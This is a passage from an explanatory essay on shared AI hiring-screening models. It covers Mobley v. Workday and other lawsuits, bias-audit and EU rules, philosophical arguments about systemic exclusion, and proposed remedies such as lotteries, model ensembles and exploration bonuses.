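| Can a vendor be liable? | Yes, as the employers' agent | No, it only supplies software | Yes, if employers delegated hiring tasks to it |
| Does the AI take part in rejecting people? | Yes, sometimes automatically | No, employers decide | Plausible, not proven |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes | No, they look only at qualifications | Not decided |
| Do the employers share one system? | Yes | No, features and settings differ | Enough alleged to notify applicants, otherwise not decided |

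### The position in late 2026

Several rulings in 2026 allowed the case to proceed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains Lin's March 6 ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, according to HR Dive, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

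On June 22, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that, under the ruling, a vendor acting as an agent can be directly liable in California for its own conduct. One state's law might therefore apply to a vendor's decisions for employers across the country.

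The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026, the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. It also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it confirmed that Workday didn't possess the data, even though they are stored on its servers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that Workday keeps each customer's data in a separate account, which its contracts prevent it from freely accessing. To follow applicants from one employer to another, the plaintiffs would need data from many companies.

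On September 14, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would cover people who hadn't signed up. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that for most of them, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored their applications. Certification may also be difficult because a class needs adequate lawyers, and Lin said in January that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

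### Treating an applicant's score as a consumer report

In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a lawsuit in California against Eightfold, a vendor that scores how well applicants suit a job. They allege that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that also governs credit files, and that Eightfold supplied them without the required safeguards. Because the claim is about notice and access, they don't have to show that the scores disadvantage a particular group. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

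If the Act applies, an employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that produced the report, and that company usually has 30 days to investigate.

The main legal dispute is whether a screening vendor is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor can argue that it only helps each employer analyze that employer's own applications. In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the Act can cover algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

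Notice alone would help someone who is repeatedly rejected. They could learn that one vendor had scored them for several employers, something many people in the Workday collective may be unable to show. If the vendor's profile of them wrongly omitted a degree, they could have it corrected once instead of arguing with each employer.

These rights would help an applicant less if their data are accurate but the model underrates them. A pymetrics applicant could confirm that the games recorded their reaction times correctly but could not dispute how much weight the model gave those times. The Act also lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the files they disclose on request, so applicants might depend on the employer's copy to see the score.

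### What discrimination law leaves out

Suppose a model used by 50 employers underrates anyone who lists their jobs in an unusual order, and that such people are equally common in every race, sex and age group. The model could reject all of them at all 50 employers without lowering any group's selection rate relative to another's. Neither the employers nor the vendor would have caused a disparate impact, and US employers may generally reject applicants for any reason the law doesn't forbid, even a bad one.

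Disability law comes closer to protecting individuals, since it covers tests that screen out even one person because of a disability. Behm's father could therefore complain without group statistics. But someone without a disability would have no such claim if the same test misjudged them.

Discrimination law also usually examines one employer at a time. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, US guidelines assess selection rates job by job, and those rates can't show whether every employer rejected the same person. Suing the vendor, as Mobley did, brings many employers' decisions into one case, but the plaintiffs still have to prove harm to a protected group.

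### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring. An employer can't use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large differences between groups.

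The city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The combined figures can hide severe disparities, as in the pymetrics data. An auditor with several employers' data might also be able to count the people whom all of them rejected, but the rules require only group rates.

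Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

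### Delayed rules in Europe

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is classified as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design their products so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to monitor the software and tell applicants they are using it. Applicants will be able to ask an employer to explain the software's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

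These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027. Regulating the vendor makes sense when many employers share a model, since one correction can reach every client. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often different employers reject the same person.

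EU data protection law gives applicants some rights to see and correct their data. It also restricts automated decisions and often entitles people to contest them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose clients routinely follow its scores.

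### Federal enforcement in the United States

US federal agencies have moved away from enforcing disparate impact claims. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024. But on April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

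Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal that law. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. Since October 1, 2026, for example, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for federal investigations when the evidence is spread across many employers. The EEOC can demand records from a vendor before anyone sues, as it did with Kronos. Mobley's lawyers had to ask a court for Workday's customer data, and the court refused.

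## Is it unfair to be rejected everywhere by the same mistake?

An applicant rejected by 50 employers because of the same quirk in a shared model usually has no remedy under US discrimination law, but may still have a moral complaint. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that such a complaint can be justified, even though a single employer that made the same mistake would not have wronged the applicant. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan are unconvinced, arguing in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that worries about shutting people out give no reason to prefer that employers use different models.

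### One employer's arbitrary decision

Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. A rejected applicant would probably call this arbitrary, but it isn't obvious what the complaint means, since the manager does follow a rule, as any screening model does. The rule may be impossible to explain, and applicants have good reasons to want an explanation. It can expose racial bias or let them correct false information, but then their objection is to the bias or the false information rather than to arbitrariness.

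Creel and Hellman think that calling the rule arbitrary most plausibly means that it serves the employer's own goals badly, since shoelaces don't predict good work. They find this an odd complaint from an applicant, because it implies that an employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. A mistake about one person also doesn't show that a method is arbitrary in this sense, because every method misjudges someone. The applicant would need evidence that another method would work better overall.

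If a factory hires Jane and rejects Joe, who is equally good at the work, Joe's complaint is again that the factory is pursuing its own goal badly. The rejection may seem unfair in a different way, because like cases deserve like treatment, but Jane and Joe are alike only in relation to that goal.

Employers can still wrong applicants by rejecting them because of their race, or by advertising one set of criteria and using another. For Creel and Hellman, the first is wrong because it is discrimination and the second because it breaks a promise. They are unsure how often an applicant's wasted effort is enough to oblige the employer to follow the advertised criteria.

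### What repetition changes

A screening model can pick up an arbitrary rule by overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in its training data. In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, the few Williams College graduates in the data all happened to be terrible employees, so the model learns to reject Williams graduates. A good applicant from Williams loses one opportunity if only one employer uses the model, but loses most opportunities in the field if most employers use it or train their own models on the same data.

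Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a large part of an important area of life requires a justification. They don't defend this at length, but they point out that many moral theories would support it, since the person may be unable to develop their abilities, have too little freedom to shape their life, or end up at the bottom of a social hierarchy. The complaint is stronger the more opportunities a person loses and the more those opportunities matter, so a model that only two employers share raises less concern.

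Arbitrariness matters when someone is rejected everywhere because it removes a possible justification for the exclusion. An accurate model at least helps employers find good staff, but a rule against Williams graduates doesn't. Creel and Hellman think that if the exclusion is severe enough, even an accurate model's usefulness to employers may not justify it.

The argument doesn't depend on race or sex. The rejected Williams graduates could come equally from every group, and the model could pass every standard test of fairness between groups. The argument therefore covers people whom discrimination law leaves out. It also leads Creel and Hellman to look for ways to stop mistakes from repeating instead of trying to find each one, because anyone who could reliably identify the misjudged applicants could have judged them correctly.

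But if no single employer wrongs the applicant, it is unclear who does. Each employer adds only one rejection and may not know about the others. Creel later avoids this difficulty by judging the whole system.

### Could the people shut out reasonably object?

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To apply the test, we compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. Many small losses therefore can't outweigh one person's large loss simply by being numerous.

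Creel applies this test to monoculture in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan describe. The people shut out could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

The earlier example of five employers shows how the comparison might go. Independent decisions cut the number of people who fail every screen from 400 to about ten, but the 600 people who would have passed all five now pass three on average. Losing two chances out of five is a smaller burden than having no chance, so the 400 have the stronger complaint.

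The result changes if we count jobs instead of screens. When the number of jobs is fixed, anyone who gains a job under the alternative takes it from someone else, who can object just as strongly. The alternative has only moved the exclusion from one person to another, which Creel's condition rules out. The contractualist argument is therefore strongest where passing a screen has some value of its own, or where the same people would otherwise go without work for years.

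In the abstract of a USC talk, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel wrote that many philosophers have called consistent, arbitrary exclusion wrong, but that why and when it is unfair "has not yet been established".

### One test for everyone

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), a paper Creel co-wrote, makes the related argument that too many opportunities should not depend on one test, even a good one. It bases this on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities.

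They use a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives the best of everything to its warriors, whom it selects by a contest at age 16. Warriors' children usually win because they have had better food and training. Even if the society corrected this by raising all children in the same academies, a child with a gift for writing would still have no route to a good life, and neither would a potentially excellent warrior whose skills the contest doesn't measure.

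Fishkin judges bottlenecks by severity and legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects, and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference. Legitimacy depends on how well the bottleneck's use can be justified. A shared screening model becomes a more severe bottleneck as more employers adopt it, and more severe still if nobody reads the applications it rejects. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can be reason enough to intervene even if the model is legitimate, so their argument also applies to some people whom the model judges correctly.

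The remedy they want is to give many different people several chances at things those people value, rather than variety in models for its own sake. They describe a society in which one algorithm controls every opportunity but gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. In their view, that society has the kind of pluralism that matters most, while a society with dozens of different models that all favor the same small group lacks it.

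This brings them closer to Hedden and Raghavan than the two papers' conclusions suggest, since both care mainly about who ends up with opportunities. They disagree about whether sharing a model keeps the same people out. The pymetrics models were only a partial bottleneck, since every applicant Bommasani and colleagues tested passed some of them.

### Does passing a screen matter without a job?

Creel argues in a manuscript that an applicant has a chance at a job only if the model's score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a rejected applicant had a chance while preparing the application or playing the vendor's games, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began.

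This argument succeeds against Creel's definition, but it fits some applicants better than others. A team can reach the playoffs by winning more games, but a Williams graduate can't change which college they attended, so the model had determined the result before they applied. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that such a person may still have had a chance, because nobody knew the outcome. That is true, but this chance exists only because nobody has noticed the model's flaw, so it is worth little.

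Their more important reply is that passing a screen does little good if the person doesn't get the job. They accept some exceptions. An applicant may be encouraged to learn that they passed, an interview provides practice, and being considered by a human may be valuable in itself. If so, there is a case for spreading these benefits more evenly, because a fifth interview is probably worth less to someone than a first.

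The reply works well for applicants who pass the screen but never hear about it or get an interview, but less well when a recruiter might have corrected the model's mistake. If five employers use separate models and one model wrongly rejects an applicant, recruiters at the other four may still see the application. If all five share the model, no recruiter sees it. The same number of people may get jobs either way, but an applicant the model underrates loses every chance to show that it was wrong.

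### Unequal merit and unequal chances

Another form of the objection about exclusion is that a shared model gives each person either a certain job or no chance at all, while separate models give most people a chance somewhere in between. The philosopher John Broome has argued that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it.

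Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified. Broome thinks people with somewhat weaker claims should still get a smaller chance, as in a weighted lottery, but they point out that he offers little argument for this. Perhaps fairness requires only that the job go to the person with the strongest claim.

That refutes the idea that every applicant must have a chance at every job, but it doesn't address the complaint of someone the model has misjudged. If two people are equally qualified and a quirk makes every employer's model prefer the same one, their claims are still equal, so Broome's principle applies directly.

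Hedden and Raghavan also argue that even if fairness requires giving people chances between 0 and 100%, a system that does so may be further from the ideal than one that doesn't. Suppose two people want one job, and their fair chances are 90% and 10%. If the stronger candidate is certain to get it, each person's chance is 10 percentage points from what is fair. If a coin toss decides, each is 40 points away. They compare favoring the coin toss because fairness requires intermediate chances to closing soup kitchens because a just society wouldn't need any.

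The logic is sound, but the result depends on the candidates' fair chances. If these are 60% and 40%, guaranteeing the better candidate the job misses them by 40 points, while a coin toss misses by 10. Certainty is closer only if the better candidate's fair chance is above 75% and the model picks that candidate. Monoculture therefore does worst by this standard when candidates are almost equally good, which is also when a small quirk in the model is most likely to decide between them.

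Monoculture can also give candidates intermediate chances of being hired, since a shared model can include randomness. Under polyculture, separate models with fixed rankings give everyone a certain result once the order in which firms hire is settled. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, A and C get the jobs. If Firm 2 hires first, A and B get them. B and C have intermediate chances only if nobody knows which firm will go first.

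### The same people year after year

Long unemployment usually does more harm than a short spell, so it matters whether the same people keep losing. Take 1,000 workers and 900 jobs that each last a year. Over five years, there are 500 person-years of unemployment however employers choose, but the distribution can vary greatly:

| Years without work | Same people miss out every year | New people miss out at random each year |
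|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 590 |
| One | 0 | 328 |
| Two | 0 | 73 |
| Three or more | 100 | 9 |

In the middle column, 100 people are unemployed for all five years. They have a strong complaint even though the number of jobs is fixed, because the alternative would replace a few very long spells of unemployment with many short ones.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that polyculture would produce anything like the last column. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its favorite, and B goes unhired. The next year both rankings reverse, so the firms swap employees and B again gets no job. If the firms had shared one ranking and it had reversed, a different person would have missed out in the second year. Hedden and Raghavan add that any decent model will respond to new credentials and recent job performance, so its rankings should change over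 time.

They also argue that polyculture could make employment more unequal over time. If separate models together identify the best candidates more accurately, they will tend to choose the same people every year, whereas a noisier shared model's choices might vary more from year to year.

These replies show that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover, but they are less convincing about repeated mistakes. If accurate models leave out the same 100 people each year, those people are the least qualified, which may trouble Jain and colleagues but isn't the arbitrary exclusion that concerned Creel and Hellman. A model with a lasting quirk will keep rejecting the people it underrates, even if everything else about it changes. Those people also can't build up the recent job performance that would improve their scores, much as people who can't borrow have no repayments to add to their credit files.

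Hedden and Raghavan observe that if need counts as well as merit, a person who got a job last year has a weaker claim to one this year. A model that only predicts performance does not account for this, whether one firm uses it or many do.

### Effort, gaming and inspection

Hedden and Raghavan raise two worries about agency that they have heard in conversation but not seen in print. One is that a shared model prevents people from improving their prospects. After a rejection, an applicant can normally rewrite a résumé or practice for interviews, but this won't help if the next firm receives the same stored score.

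They reply that this describes only a crude form of monoculture, since a better model would reward things people can change, such as education. They also point out that polyculture may be unfair in rewarding extra effort, because wealthier people can afford to send more applications. Both points are reasonable, but the crude form exists. For example, pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, a long time for someone out of work. Effort also helps only if people know what to improve, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed.

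The opposite worry is that sharing a model gives applicants too much reason to game it, raising their scores without getting better at the work. Suppose an applicant can spend a month either learning a trick that adds ten points to one model's score or improving skills that add three points to every model's score. If ten firms share a model, the trick adds ten points at all of them and is clearly the better choice. If each firm uses a different model, the trick helps at only one firm, while the skills still help at all ten.

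But Hedden and Raghavan note that gaming a single firm may still help. If an applicant is eight points short at all ten firms, gaining three points everywhere gets them no offers, while gaming one firm gets them one. So neither system reliably rewards honest effort, and their conclusion that agency doesn't settle the question seems right.

They also claim that monoculture may make bias easier to find and remove, because every outcome comes from one ranking. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since researchers could rerun the models on people who had never applied for the jobs, which would be impossible with hundreds of human recruiters. But the company had to agree to provide the data, and the Workday plaintiffs have failed to get comparable records. Pooled figures had also hidden the racial disparities. A single model is easier to inspect only if someone has access and runs the right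 tests, and tests for group bias won't identify the individuals whom Creel and Hellman worry about.

### From full rankings to screening thresholds

Hedden and Raghavan study a market in which algorithms rank every candidate, firms fill every job and people play no part in the decisions. They choose this as the most extreme form of monoculture, and infer that if it is fairly harmless, weaker forms probably are too. But most screening differs from their model in kind as well as degree. For example, pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations was not fixed.

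Every film awards show can choose the same actor, so Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize, although the shows might then try to differ. Passing a screen is more like winning an award than getting a job, because one applicant can pass at every firm. Sharing a model can therefore reduce the number of people whom recruiters consider. Hedden and Raghavan's defense then depends on the claim that passing a screen matters little if the applicant doesn't get a job.

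Thresholds also weaken their point that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. When firms rank applicants, a runner-up can move up as others take jobs, but hiring others doesn't help someone who falls below a shared threshold. Suppose the five employers in the earlier example have 700 jobs between them, and their shared model passes 600 of the 1,000 applicants. Unless the employers lower the threshold, 100 jobs stay empty while 400 people have no work. With independent screens, about 990 people would pass at least one, and the employers could fill every job.

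Such shortages were probably uncommon at pymetrics's clients, since the average position had roughly 1,400 recommended applicants. When so many people pass, employers can fill their jobs whether or not they share a model, so the fixed-places argument holds.

A weaker form of monoculture can be worse for some people than the extreme one. In the earlier example of two colleges whose scores were identical for one group but independent for the other, 38% of the first group got a place. If the colleges had used the same score for everyone, 50% of that group would have got one.

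Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their models leave out the delays and failed searches in real markets, and they make no claim about medicine or criminal justice. But they extend their conclusion to lending, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. That assumption is less plausible than a fixed number of jobs, because a lender that thinks too few applicants are safe can lend less.

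Creel gave Hedden and Raghavan feedback on their paper, but Creel's PhilPeople profile lists no reply to it. The closest thing to a reply is the pymetrics study, in which Bommasani, Creel and their colleagues argue that systemic rejection could drive some people out of the labor force and waste their talent. The most important missing evidence in this dispute is whether people who failed every screen stayed unemployed longer than similar applicants. They couldn't show this because they had no data on who was eventually hired.

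## Would more variety help? Diversity, lotteries and combined models

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce repeated rejection, although nobody yet knows how much lasting harm it does. Employers could use different models, draw lots for some interviews, combine their models into a more accurate one, or try applicants whose scores are uncertain. Governments could limit vendors' market shares or monitor repeated rejection. Some of these measures conflict. For example, combining models makes scores more accurate but leaves every applicant with a single score again.

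### Choosing among equally accurate models

For many prediction tasks, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for some individuals. Creel and Hellman suggested that each employer pick one of these models at random. In principle, no employer would have to accept a worse model.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much such models differ in practice. They used data modeled on the records of a large hospital that had to choose patients for a care program with limited places. A patient counted as qualified if they would have at least a set number of chronic illnesses the following year. In each of 250 simulations, the models chose from 1,000 patients. The researchers varied the models by using different facts about the patients, training on different samples, shuffling the training data, or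 altering a finished model until its accuracy began to fall.

Any two of the resulting selections agreed on roughly 95% of patients. If a program has 250 places for 1,000 patients, 95% agreement means that each model would accept 25 of the 750 patients the other rejects.

In one setting, 32% of patients were qualified and the program had places for 25%. Each selection missed a little under a third of the qualified patients. Depending on how the researchers varied the models, 10% to 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of them. At the top of that range, about a thousand models together found hardly anyone a single model had missed. Changing the facts the models used or the training sample produced more variety than shuffling the data or altering the finished model.

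Jain and colleagues compare these results with every possible selection that would have included just as many qualified patients. Two of those selections, picked at random, would agree about only 75% of people. But a hospital could identify them only once it knew who had become ill, so the models would need better information, not just better model-building, to reach that 75%. The equally good models also consistently gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, and choosing a different one of these models would not have fixed that.

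All of these models learned from one hospital's records. Employers that use different tests might disagree more, although language models from rival companies still shared many errors when they scored the same résumés. Different tests also take applicants more time, because someone who could reuse one set of game results for every pymetrics client would have to take a new assessment for each vendor.

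### Drawing lots near the cutoff

A lottery can create second chances even if every employer uses the same model. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for lotteries partly from Broome's view that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. They also argue that a model's scores are uncertain, so if every decision-maker always follows them, all will make the same mistakes.

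In a full lottery, everyone's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that this can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 1% chance, the second patient would occasionally get it. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the highest scores and fills the remaining places by drawing lots among people near the cutoff.

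Suppose five employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each interviews 20 of them. Of the applicants ranked 1 to 10, 80% are suited to the job, compared with 70% of those ranked 11 to 20 and 60% of those ranked 21 to 30. In a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top ten and draws the other ten at random from those ranked 11 to 30.

| | Top 20 interviewed | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
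| Suitable people among one employer's 20 interviews | 15 | 14.5 |
| People with at least one interview | 20 | 29.4 |
| Suitable people with at least one interview | 15 | 20.6 |

Each employer interviews 0.5 fewer suitable applicants on average, but five or six more suitable applicants get at least one interview. Their interviews come from the applicants ranked 11 to 20, who would each have had five but now get two or three on average, with a 3% chance of getting none. The 70 lowest-ranked applicants gain nothing.

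The employers also have to draw separately. If the vendor held one draw and sent everyone the same list, only 20 people would get interviews, just as before.

Jain and colleagues simulated a partial lottery for half the places. When there were places for a quarter of applicants and claims followed a bell curve, the lottery lowered the expected share of suitable people by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it reduced systemic rejection by over 20%, though that doesn't necessarily mean more people get jobs.

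The researchers also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate choosing unemployed people for job-search help and training. The programs aimed to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When the models selected the quarter of people at highest risk, only 63.3% of those selected stayed unemployed that long. A partial lottery for half the places lowered this figure by just 0.8%. When a model's choices are wrong more than a third of the time, drawing lots among people with similar scores loses little accuracy.

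Lotteries can also target people about whom models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 selected. They drew lots for the remaining places, with each person's chance depending on how many models had selected them. For one type of model, this method assigned 32% of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by 0.2%. Assigning the same number of places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered it by 0.6%.

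Both methods mainly help borderline applicants. If a quirk puts a good applicant near the bottom of every model's ranking, they still have no chance. A third method comes closer to helping such people. It identifies the 20% of people who least resemble those in the training data, then holds a lottery within that group for any places its members would have received. But those places made up only 1% to 3% of the total, so each person in the group had roughly a 1% to 4% chance.

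On the hospital data, a single model with a lottery near the cutoff usually produced at least as much variety as a thousand models without one. According to *Allocation Multiplicity*, the share of qualified patients among those selected fell by less than one percentage point in three of the four main settings and by about two points in the fourth.

Lotteries also face the objection that Hedden and Raghavan raised against Broome, that the best candidate should get the place. In the example above, an applicant ranked 12th who loses all five draws could complain that employers interviewed people who looked less suitable on the only evidence available. Jain, Creel and Wilson reply that the apparent loss may fall within the model's margin of error. This only partly answers the complaint, because a noisy score is still evidence, and the employers do interview slightly fewer suitable people. But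 the complaint is fairly weak when one applicant has a 70% chance of being suitable and the other has a 60% chance, and much stronger when the lottery extends far down the ranking.

The three also rule out lotteries for some decisions. Randomizing criminal verdicts would be unfair, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case. They don't think the ordinary inconsistency of human recruiters is a good substitute for a lottery, because prejudice makes recruiters' mistakes fall more often on the same groups.

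### Combining everyone's models

Firms whose separate estimates contain different information could also average them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* tests this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values follow a bell curve. The errors in each estimate have a standard deviation half that of the true values. The paper compares three cases: all firms share a single estimate of each candidate, each firm makes its own, or all firms share an ensemble, which here is the average of their separate estimates.

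Firms selected the best candidates with the shared average, slightly weaker ones with separate estimates, and the weakest with the single shared estimate. This order held for every number of firms tested, both when the firms took turns hiring one person each and when they had ten jobs each and competed for candidates who had their own preferences.

Averaging the firms' estimates works because independent errors partly cancel out. With 25 firms, it cuts the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 to 0.1. When firms decide separately, each decision uses only one of the 25 estimates.

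The winning arrangement is itself a monoculture, since every firm uses the same ranking. It beat the single shared estimate because it drew on 25 times as many observations of each candidate. The ordinary monoculture therefore hurt firms by leaving out information, not by making them agree. Real models would gain less from averaging because their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two firms' errors were 0.5, averaging 25 estimates would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.36.

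Applicants may still prefer separate estimates. Suppose five employers share a cutoff and pass everyone whose estimated value is above it, and the errors in their estimates are as large as in the simulation. A strong applicant's true value is half a standard deviation above the cutoff, and a weak applicant's is half a standard deviation below it.

| Estimates the employers use | Strong applicant fails all five | Weak applicant passes at least one |
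|---|---|---|
| One shared estimate | 16% | 16% |
| Five separate, independent errors | 0.01% | 58% |
| Five separate, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.5% | 41% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Average of five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

Separate estimates are the least likely to shut out the strong applicant, but they also let through many weak applicants, whom recruiters must then turn away. Using the average lets through far fewer weak applicants, but any mistake is repeated at all five employers. When errors overlap, the average shuts out the strong applicant more than six times as often as separate estimates do.

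Hedden and Raghavan point out that averaging also makes gaming less attractive. In the earlier example with ten models, the trick that adds ten points to one model's score would raise the average by only one point, while better skills would raise it by three.

But an ensemble may be impractical. If one firm's model uses a personality test and another's uses social media profiles, someone would have to collect both for every applicant, even if each adds little once the other is known. If the separate judgments come from hiring managers, every manager would have to assess every candidate, and there would be little point in having an algorithm.

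Pooling data among rivals could also raise competition concerns. In the United States, lawsuits allege that landlords used RealPage, a shared rent-pricing program, to fix rents illegally. *Algorithmic Pluralism* suggests that these cases could be a precedent for using competition law against shared algorithms. Employers compete for staff, so a pool that included pay offers would probably attract particular suspicion.

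### Trying applicants the model is unsure about

Even a very accurate average can go out of date or neglect people who are rarely hired. A model gets data on how well someone works only if an employer hires them, so an early underestimate may never be corrected. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

In one illustrative model, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone sees the same few early trials and then picks the option with the better record. Under monoculture, they see all earlier results, while under polyculture they are split into groups and see only their own group's results.

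Suppose option A's true success rate is 60% and option B's is 50%. In five early trials of each, A succeeds twice and B three times, so everyone begins with B. If they share results, they return to A only if B's observed success rate falls below 40%. Three failures in a row would be enough, but the chance of that in the next three trials is only one in eight. With ten separate groups, the chance that at least one sees three failures in its next three trials is 74%. That group will try A again and may discover that it is better.

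In simulations with 1,000 choices, the groups' combined records were more likely to point to the better option when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, with enough choices, separate groups identify the better option more often than one group does, whatever the true success rates. Here, identifying the better option means that the combined records of all the groups point to it. An individual group may keep choosing the worse option, so someone has to collect the groups' results before everyone can benefit.

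Hiring differs because even firms with identical rankings have to move down the list, which gives some lower-ranked candidates a trial. So Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that started with separate information still hired better people and misjudged fewer candidates than firms that started with the same information. Firms that pooled all their starting information hired much better people than either group and left about as many candidates misjudged as the firms with separate information.

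This is weaker evidence for variety than the two-option result. The separate firms start with more information in total, because each has its own early observations of every candidate. The simulation also lets every firm see how the other firms' employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge is unrealistic.

A shared model can also explore if its developers design it to. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built such a model using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

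The model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty.

An applicant with a predicted chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 2 percentage points scores about 16. Another with a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 5 points scores about 20 and gets the interview. The bonus for uncertainty is largest for people whose combination of education, experience and other characteristics is rare in the data, and it shrinks as the model learns more about people like them.

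Li and colleagues compared this model with a standard one that had no bonus and with the company's recruiters. Both models trained on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then chose as many people from the 2018–19 applicants as the recruiters had:

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
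| Interviewees who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Compared with the recruiters, the exploring model more than doubled both the hiring rate and the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. It produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. In theory, exploration should eventually make up for this shortfall, but it had not done so over these 16 months.

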